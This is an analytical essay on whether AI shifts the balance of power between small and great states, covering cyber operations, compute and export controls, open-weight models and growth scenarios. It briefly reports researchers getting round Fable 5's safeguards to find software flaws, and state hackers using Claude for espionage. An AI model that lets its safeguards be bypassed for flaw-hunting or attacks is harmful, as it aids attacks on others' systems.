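So far, the main effect of drones has been to inflict heavy losses on any army that attacks on a large scale. The Latvian intelligence service believes that drones reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. A stalemate suits a weak state that only wants to survive, but it also lets the stronger state keep the territory it has already taken. Ukraine has used drones to slow the Russian army but has been unable to drive it out, partly because Russian drones slow Ukrainian attacks too. A long stalemate also favors the side that can replace its losses for longer, usually the larger state.

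### Does AI help weak states in cyberspace?

Cyber operations let a poor country attack a distant rich one without ships or missiles. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, perhaps 6 per cent of the country's national income. Most of this theft did not require advanced AI, though Anthropic reported that year that North Koreans had used its models to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

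*Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could help smaller states much more. Effective cyber weapons have so far required scarce experts, and they usually stop working once defenders discover them. If agents can supply the expertise, a state with "good-enough" AI could disrupt or deter a larger power. The paper predicted that a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away, which already looks much too long.

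They also give reasons to doubt that the weak will gain overall. The leading powers will have the best models, and organisations with little money or expertise may be unable to defend themselves. In their experiments, they trained an attacking agent and a defending agent in turn on a simulated network, and each could adapt to the other's improvements after retraining. Defenders may therefore keep up, but only if they have the resources to keep retraining.

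### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made it much easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws in software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this eventually helps defenders, but only if they fix the flaws they find. When each side independently finds 90 of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 left to use if the defender fixes all 90, but about 74 if the defender fixes only 18.

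The record for 2026 is closer to the second case. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws before others had access to anything as capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be minor or already being fixed, so the figure does not measure how many an attacker could use.

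The named launch partners were nearly all American, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. This gave large American companies a head start, and limits on foreign access to the strongest models could lengthen it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes anxiety among middle powers and argues that they will be stronger if they work together. But other countries also benefit from some of the work done in America. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a ministry in a poor country can install the same update as an American bank, if it has someone to do so.

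Great powers are also among the first to use AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group broke into only a few of them. China had many skilled hackers before this, so AI let it do more of what it could already do. A state with very few hackers might gain proportionally more, but it would start with much less capability.

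So far, cyber operations have been more useful for theft, spying and disruption than for winning wars. About an hour before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat and cut off thousands of modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. This did not stop Ukraine from defending Kyiv. Ukraine had been improving its cyber defences for years, and Western companies helped it move government data to servers abroad.

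## Which states have the inputs to advanced AI, access to it and the capacity to use it?

Ukraine relied on Western companies for safe servers, and most countries also rely on foreign companies for advanced AI. The United States and China have most of the computing power, money and leading developers. But a finished model is far easier to move between countries than the machines used to train it, and small states make some of those machines.

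### Who has the compute, money and researchers

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes AI as a contest between two countries. The table combines its figures for compute and for models in 2024 with later ones from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

| Input | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI chip cluster performance, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
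| Private AI investment, 2025 | About $286 billion | $12.4 billion | – |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe 3 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 |

All these figures are rough. The compute shares match those in a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group, which estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The Chinese investment figure leaves out much state funding. Epoch AI also keeps the list of notable models, which counts a model as notable if, for example, it set a record or is widely used. South Korea produced one notable model for every 6.5 million inhabitants in 2025, close to the American rate of one for every 5.8 million, but Brookings judges that Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

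China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented. A small state that pays for good universities can lose its graduates in the same way.

American firms, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. It now makes some of them in Arizona. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

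### Why most states can run a frontier model but not train one

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the necessary computing from the number of weights that the model uses for each token:

computing to train = 6 × weights used × tokens in the training data

computing to run = 2 × weights used × tokens read or written

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing as using it to read and write 45 trillion tokens. If 1,000 officials in a ministry each use 10,000 tokens a day, they will take more than 12,000 years to use 45 trillion. A country of 10 million people using AI at the same rate would take only 15 months, so AI for a whole population is not cheap. But a government can start with one ministry and add others as it finds the money, whereas it would get little use from a half-trained model.

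The formula for training also leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the later stage in which a model practises tasks by trial and error. Brookings expects five leading American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union is seeking about €30 billion of public and private money for up to seven AI "gigafactories", the first of which should open around mid-2028. The five companies would spend €30 billion in about 18 days at their 2026 rate.

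To run a model, a user mainly needs enough memory to hold its weights. A trillion weights stored at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has more than twice that memory and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Most governments can afford to buy one or rent one abroad, but they also need technicians and a reliable electricity supply to use it.

### How Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026

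Foreign access to the best American models was widening at the start of June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency would get Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for Project Glasswing. Anthropic also added about 150 partners to the roughly 50 already in the project, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Free Press Journal names India, Japan, France and Germany among the countries that gained access.

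On 9 June Anthropic released two newer versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone.

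The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China. That argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5, because Anthropic itself called that model better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

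On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that this first clearance did not cover Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI introduced its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to The Next Web (2026), there were about 20, and the government had approved each by name. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default.

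The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. The government later dropped the limits on OpenAI too. According to Fortune, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised American agencies more access to its strongest models before release. When Fable 5 returned, the company was still negotiating over which foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

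The cut-off was short and narrower than some accounts suggest. It did not affect Anthropic's other models, presumably including the Mythos Preview that the new foreign partners had just received, so most users could switch to a slightly worse model. But foreign governments had no say in the decision and almost no warning. A model on an American company's servers stops working as soon as the company turns it off, whereas an air force can keep flying American fighters for a while without new spare parts.

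TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* connects this kind of dependence with the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that whoever controls a hub of the world economy can cut others off from it and watch what passes through it. AI companies can do both. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Segal adds that AI companies could cut off a weak state on their own initiative, perhaps in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

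### Open-weight models, distillation and falling prices

Once a country has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can switch it off. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, though benchmarks may overstate the ability of models whose developers train with those tests in mind.

How much a lag matters depends on the speed of progress. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

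best model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open models lag the best model by four months and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, the best model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open models can. If task length doubles every two months, the same lag means tasks four times as long. Open models could therefore stay four months behind while falling further behind in usefulness.

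Developers can shorten the lag by distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic has since tried to make distillation harder. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed some distillation requests to a weaker model. Closing the best models to foreigners would also slow distillation by keeping those models' answers from foreign developers.

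Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that foreign open models are much better for national independence than foreign closed ones, but still leave states partly dependent. The developer of an open model can decide not to publish its next one. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme switched the base of its Southeast Asian language model from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen, replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one.

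Prices are also falling. OpenAI said that its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output costs $5.50 on Terra and $11 on Sol. Lower prices help poor countries pay for AI but don't protect them if Washington orders another cut-off.

### Chokepoints held by small states

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If it stopped selling them, chipmakers could not expand their most advanced production, and no rival could replace it for years. Taiwan holds a similar position in chip production. The Netherlands has 18 million people and Taiwan 23 million, so both are small next to the United States and China.

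These positions give a small state something to bargain with, but would be hard to use against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, including the light source, and Washington claims the right to control some foreign equipment made with American technology. The Netherlands has mostly used its chokepoint on America's behalf, by refusing to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Existing machines would keep running for a time after sales stopped, so a cutoff would take effect slowly. Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, and stopping chip exports would wreck its own economy.

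A great power can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their chip technology as a weapon, because mutual dependence already gives everyone a reason for restraint. That seems right for a small state acting alone, which would suffer first in a trade war. Chatham House nevertheless thinks countries with existing industrial strengths can gain influence by specialising in one part of the supply chain, but most poor states have no such industry to build on.

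### Carnegie's four scenarios

Middle powers are states below the great powers that still have considerable wealth or industry, such as Japan, Canada and South Korea. Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that middle powers' best strategy depends on the speed of AI progress and the frontier premium. The premium is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. The two variables produce four possible worlds, and the table adds who would probably gain in each.

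| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage: any country that puts cheap models to good use | Tiered Access: the leading country and the allies it trusts |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die: countries that can reorganise quickly | Chokepoint World: the leading country and states that control something it needs |

Adopt for Advantage is the most promising world for a poor state. Nearly everyone has good AI, and states have time to train people and fix the electricity supply. Ding's diffusion theory fits this world best. In Transform or Die, the models are just as easy to get, but countries with slow governments or rigid industries fall behind quickly, though a small state with a capable government might do well.

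Tiered Access makes a country's alliances more valuable. The best systems are much better than the alternatives but improve slowly, so an excluded country has time to negotiate or find another supplier.

In Winter-Levy and colleagues' Chokepoint World, large amounts of compute produce dramatic gains, and the leading companies learn to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so its models also pull further ahead of China's. Washington then limits access to the strongest systems because of their military and cyber uses. An ally with no leverage could lose access, while a supplier of essential equipment would be in a much better position.

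At the end of 2026, progress is fast and open models are months behind the frontier, so the world is somewhere between Transform or Die and Chokepoint World. The June restrictions were a brief example of Chokepoint World. The premium on having the best models also varies by use. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, health care and shipping. Cheap models might therefore be adequate for a country's hospitals but dangerously weak for defending its computer networks.

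Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend looking for chokepoints because they are useful in almost every scenario. But chokepoints are hard to identify in advance. Taiwan made its big investment in chips in the early 1980s, decades before anyone knew how much AI would need them.

### Can middle powers do better together?

Segal doubts that middle powers, let alone poorer countries, can control their own AI. Segal thinks countries that are behind may never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing and capital, and if AI speeds up AI research. Brookings agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China, but argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea could together keep enough capacity and choice to avoid becoming subordinate, which in the older contests would count as holding a great power off.

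Brookings proposes that a coalition concentrate on AI for machines and factories, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there, with 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The coalition would therefore avoid competing on price and sell to hospitals, power grids, railways and armed forces, which may refuse Chinese control systems however cheap they are.

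Government purchasing could provide much of the demand. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they spent 1 per cent of this on the coalition's products, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had firm orders and was responsible for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no competitor to the American companies.

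The obstacles are large. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars, but existing European and national schemes can plausibly supply tens of billions. European governments also compete over where to put the data centres. Japan's most promising project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American permission.

Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a different plan, under which Europe would combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra thinks this would deepen Europe's dependence. Anton Leicht, the researcher who proposed the plan, worries more about countries that do too little. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that if they wait until the need for AI is obvious, China may offer to build their AI infrastructure and lock them into Chinese systems.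 Both dangers are real, and a country without its own models, chips or data centres has little ability to avoid either.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that buying access to AI might be enough because AI needs factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands before it produces much of value. The makers of general-purpose technologies have also often kept only a small share of the gains. But this depends on several companies competing to sell similar models, and on their governments allowing the sales.

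### Which countries use AI most

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their economies and governments. The figures on use partly support them. Microsoft estimated how many people of working age used generative AI in the second half of 2025:

| Country or group | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% |
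| Singapore | 60.9% |
| Norway | 46.4% |
| Ireland | 44.6% |
| France | 44.0% |
| United States | 28.3% |
| Richer countries ("Global North") | 24.7% |
| Poorer countries ("Global South") | 14.1% |

Small rich states lead in the share of people who use AI, and the United States ranked 24th. But the Emirates, which leads, has about 6 million users, while the United States has about 60 million. Microsoft's measure also doesn't capture how people use AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day.

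Microsoft's estimates of AI use start from data on its own products, so they are weak for countries where other products dominate. They put use in China at about 15 per cent in the first half of 2025, while an official Chinese survey counted 515 million users that June, or 36.5 per cent of the population. The two differ in method and in whom they count, but the gap is so large that neither figure alone is a reliable basis for ranking China.

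Anthropic's September 2025 figures for its own Claude models provide a second test. Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, the United States 3.6 times, and India only 0.27 times. Across countries, 1 per cent more GDP per head went with about 0.7 per cent more use per head, so a country with ten times another's GDP per head would use Claude about five times as much per head. The figures exclude China, where Anthropic does not offer its models.

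The Emirates also want to host AI on a large scale. They have money and cheap energy, and an American-backed data centre complex called Stargate is under construction in Abu Dhabi. Chatham House expects energy-rich middle powers to benefit from AI's demand for electricity. But the Emirates need American export licences for the chips. Their data centres are also within range of Iranian drones, which directly hit two Amazon facilities in the country in March 2026.

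### Does AI widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Poorer countries use AI less, but it's harder to say whether they are falling further behind. Microsoft estimates that the gap in use between richer and poorer countries grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 in the second. The ratio between their rates of use hardly changed, because use grew by nearly 8 per cent in both groups. Much of the gap comes from older inequalities, such as unequal internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23 per cent in low-income ones.

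Most forecasts suggest that AI will widen the income gap between rich and poor countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office jobs that AI can help with, and better infrastructure and skills for using it. The estimate comes from a simulation and depends on assumptions about how quickly each country adopts AI. No good measurements exist yet of how much AI has changed income gaps between countries.

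Experiments show that AI can help people in poor countries, though unevenly. In Nigeria, a World Bank team gave secondary school pupils six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher's guidance. The pupils' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short programme. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on performance. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those doing badly did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

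## Could advanced AI raise a small state to great power, or would it entrench the leaders?

The business owners in Kenya took advice from AI but still did the work themselves. Developers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Combined with robots, it could also replace factory workers and soldiers. Some people expect this to free small states from the limits of their populations. Others expect that the first country to build AGI will pull so far ahead that no other country could catch up.

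### AI as a substitute for population

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued cautiously that AI could help small states gain power. He noted that rich countries with small populations often struggle to find recruits, so they have reason to replace soldiers with machines. Mick Ryan, an Australian general, thought that AI and robots together could make up for a small population. South Korea had already developed a semi-autonomous weapon to help guard its border with the North. Horowitz also suggested that AI could make numbers matter more in war again, because a state could field swarms of cheap robots instead of a few expensive aircraft. A small power could replace a lost swarm more quickly than a lost army.

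The current argument goes much further, because AGI could do almost any job. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, treats AI systems as extra workers. In outline,

output = technology × capital^0.3 × (human workers + AI workers × productivity of each)^0.7

where a productivity of 1 means that an AI worker does as much as a person. An AI system can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so even one that is no faster than a person does the work of 4.2 people.

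Suppose a small rich state has 3 million workers, and a large poor one has 150 million workers but only five times the total income. If the small state installs 30 million AI workers, the large one can afford five times as many.

| | Small rich state | Large poor state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 3 million | 150 million | 1 to 50 |
| AI workers | 30 million | 150 million | 1 to 5 |
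| Total, counted as human workers | 129 million | 780 million | 1 to 6 |

The small state has closed most of the gap. But if the large state were just as rich per head, it could afford 50 times as many AI workers, and the ratio would stay at 1 to 50. AI would therefore make power depend less on population and more on total wealth. Singapore would gain on India but not on the United States. A small, poor country would gain least, because its low wages would no longer attract as many foreign factories and it could not afford many machines.

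AI workers also need electricity. If each of the 30 million used one kilowatt, together they would need 30 gigawatts continuously. Norway generates more electricity per person than almost any other country, but its average output is about 18 gigawatts.

### How an early lead could compound

The argument that AI would entrench the leaders starts from its effect on research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the following steps:

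1. AI keeps improving quickly. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing each year to train notable models, and better algorithms and other refinements make that computing go further. The combined effect is like using more than 30 times as much computing every year.
2. AI systems match the best human researchers, and developers put huge numbers of copies to work, many of them on improving AI itself.
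3. The world's research effort, which has been growing by about 4 per cent a year, starts to multiply by five every year. This is the conservative scenario, and it makes research effort about ten million times as large after a decade.
4. New technology arrives much faster. It includes robots that can build factories and more robots, so industry speeds up too.

Ten million times as much effort would not make progress ten million times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects:

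growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

By this equation, a 600-fold rise in effort over ten years would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. The conservative scenario would bring more than 300 years of progress in that decade.

Physical work is the weak point in this argument, because drug trials and laboratory experiments take time however many researchers are waiting for the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. But they also model a case in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait. In that case, the ten-millionfold increase speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before the easy discoveries run out, and they concede that a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly achievable.

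*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

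How much a few months are worth depends on the speed of progress. If two countries follow the same path and one is ahead,

leader's research effort ÷ rival's = (yearly growth factor)^(lead in years)

If research effort grows fivefold a year, a six-month lead gives the leader 2.2 times as much research effort as its rival. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, and the same lead gives the leader five times as much. Both advantages are serious, but a rival with a few times as many chips could cancel them. Aschenbrenner's claim holds only if research effort grows even faster, or if there is a point at which slightly better AI can do things that slightly worse AI can't do at all.

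Sytsma uses simulations to study when a lead grows and when it fades. Two rival blocs compete on technology, how widely they use it, and hardware, and a gap in one area can widen the gaps in the others. The follower catches up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader has at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on how long the initial head start lasts and how quickly investment responds.

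These percentages are not probabilities. One setting determines whether a lead in AI technology reinforces itself, and Sytsma draws its value at random from between −0.30 and 0.50. The lead reinforces itself when the value is positive, as it is in five eighths of that range, and 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps came from such runs. So the simulations mostly show what would happen if AI greatly accelerated its own development, and the chosen range largely determines how often that happens.

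The model is more informative about when a follower can still respond. In runs that were heading for a 100-fold gap, Sytsma tested imposing strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware once its income reached five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases where technological advances did not speed up further advances, but in only 12 per cent of cases where they did.

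### How quickly could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing faster than the rest of the world, as Tom Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). With AGI, a country could use its income to produce more workers as well as more machines, so its growth might keep accelerating. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this acceleration.

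The arithmetic is simple if growth rates stay constant:

years to reach half of world output = ln(rest's output ÷ leader's output) ÷ ln((1 + leader's growth) ÷ (1 + rest's growth))

The table compares a country that starts with 25 per cent of world output (roughly the American share) with one that starts with 0.5 per cent (roughly Singapore's). The last row uses RAND's estimate that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth.

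| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to half, from 25% | Years to half, from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 23 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 43 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 146 |

The second row shows what happens if other countries copy enough to grow by 15 per cent. They might instead copy everything after a delay and then grow as fast as the leader, and the shares would stop changing. In the next table, the leader grows by 30 per cent and everyone else by 3 per cent until they have copied everything.

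| Years before the others catch up in growth | Final share, from 25% | Final share, from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.9% |

A small state could be a great power with far less than half of the world's output, since Germany has only a little over 4 per cent. But a state that started with Singapore's share would need almost ten years of extraordinary growth that no other state shared to overtake Germany, and at present open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Five years of such growth would give it about South Korea's current share, whereas the United States could pass half of world output in the same time.

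Small states do even worse if growth depends on size. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y grows as

output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

where k is a constant. If k is 0.001, an economy of 20 grows by 2 per cent a year at first and an economy of 10 by 1 per cent. After 40 years they have reached 100 and about 17, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become 6 to 1.

However, countries that trade share some of the benefits of size. If every country had the same AI, a bloc with 75 per cent of world output could outgrow an isolated United States. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output before acting alone. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. The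 same growth would take a state with 0.5 per cent to only about 4 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

Poor countries could fall far behind even if they eventually adopted every new technology. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* points out that a fixed delay matters more when the leader grows faster. A country ten years behind a leader that grows by 3 per cent a year has about three quarters of the leader's income. If the leader grows by 30 per cent a year, the same delay leaves the country with about 7 per cent.

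### Suppliers, customers and spies

No country makes everything it needs for such growth. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, because the United States, for example, would have to reinvent ASML's machines before it could make more advanced chips. A leader could accept that loss if it expected to recover within a year or two. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms.

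Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, advising a German factory on how to build better robots. German engineers could then study the robots, and the German government could tax the profits. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factory's owners might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks such a large, coordinated effort is most likely to come from a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power.

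The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which left some countries far richer than others. It describes a policy of seeking American dominance partly through technology exports. These exports earn money and make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also help those countries grow and learn.

Rivals that cannot buy an advanced model may steal it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and a country with a hundredth of the leader's chips could run only about a hundredth as many copies. Theft would therefore help China much more than it would help a small state.

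### Could a small state take the lead?

The most ambitious claim for a small state is that even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in AI and nobody attacked or embargoed it. A participant who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, argued this in an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. If AI made progress 100 times as fast as normal, six months would be worth 50 years. Foreign engineers working at human speed would still be taking apart one Israeli product when Israel had replaced it with a much better one.

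In this example, the commenter gives Israel 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much, but admits that the United States would probably catch up quickly. The example works only if the United States stays six months behind despite having far more chips, which is unlikely with compute as concentrated as it is now.

Davidson agrees that copying might be too slow in such a fast explosion, because six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective computing, but expects other countries to have powerful AI to help them copy. Firms such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the second-place AI company instead.

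The leader would also have to build very quickly. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A state with 0.5 per cent of that, or $2 trillion, would have to double its stock almost eight times to overtake everyone else, even if they built nothing. To do this in six months, it would have to double its stock about every three and a half weeks. Davidson estimates a doubling about once a year just after AGI, although faster growth might follow.

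New methods also take time to spread within a country. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A small state might adopt new methods faster because it has fewer organisations to change.

### Sabotage

If a state seemed about to dominate the world, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. In this standoff, no state tries to dominate through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres.

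Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack in time. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to start a war over data centres that look harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think one country might risk war if it could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 when it confronted the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba.

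A small state without nuclear weapons would be in much greater danger. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without risking nuclear retaliation, and a few large data centres would be easier to hit than tunnels under a mountain. Such a state could ask a great power for protection, but the protector would probably want access to the AI or control over it. The threat of sabotage may therefore work better at keeping small states out of the race than at restraining the two leaders.

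### AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main reason economic dominance might not bring military dominance. But they protect a weak state only if some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack.

AI could make missiles easier to find. Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) compares this to how American car insurers' phone apps can reveal from driving patterns whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. An army could similarly track missile launchers and submarines by combining data from hacked phones, satellites, drones and other sensors. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) adds that sensors in narrow seas, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give warning when submarines pass.

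Better tracking would threaten small arsenals first. If each launcher has the same chance, p, of escaping a surprise attack,

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − p)^(number of launchers)

| Chance that each launcher escapes | 20 launchers | 400 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 33% |

If each launcher's chance of surviving an attack fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, it would make little difference to a great power with 400 launchers, but a state like North Korea, with 20, would have only a one in three chance of being able to retaliate. That might still deter an attack, since a 2 per cent chance of retaliation was enough in the earlier example of Gallois's argument. If one surviving missile could do all the damage in that example, the attacker would have to find and destroy each of the 20 launchers with 99.9 per cent reliability.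 This calculation assumes that the launchers survive or fail separately, but a cyberattack that blocked the order to fire would disable all of them at once.

A leader might also shoot down the missiles that survived. Amadori and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Such factories would reverse the cost advantage that attackers now have over missile defences.

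The weaker side can respond with decoys, more launchers or deeper tunnels. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligent attacker would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. Bracken expects technological advantages to be brief because rivals copy or counter them. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also consider whether AGI would mainly give more people access to destructive weapons. If it did, weak states would have new ways to hold off strong ones, but terrorists would have them too.

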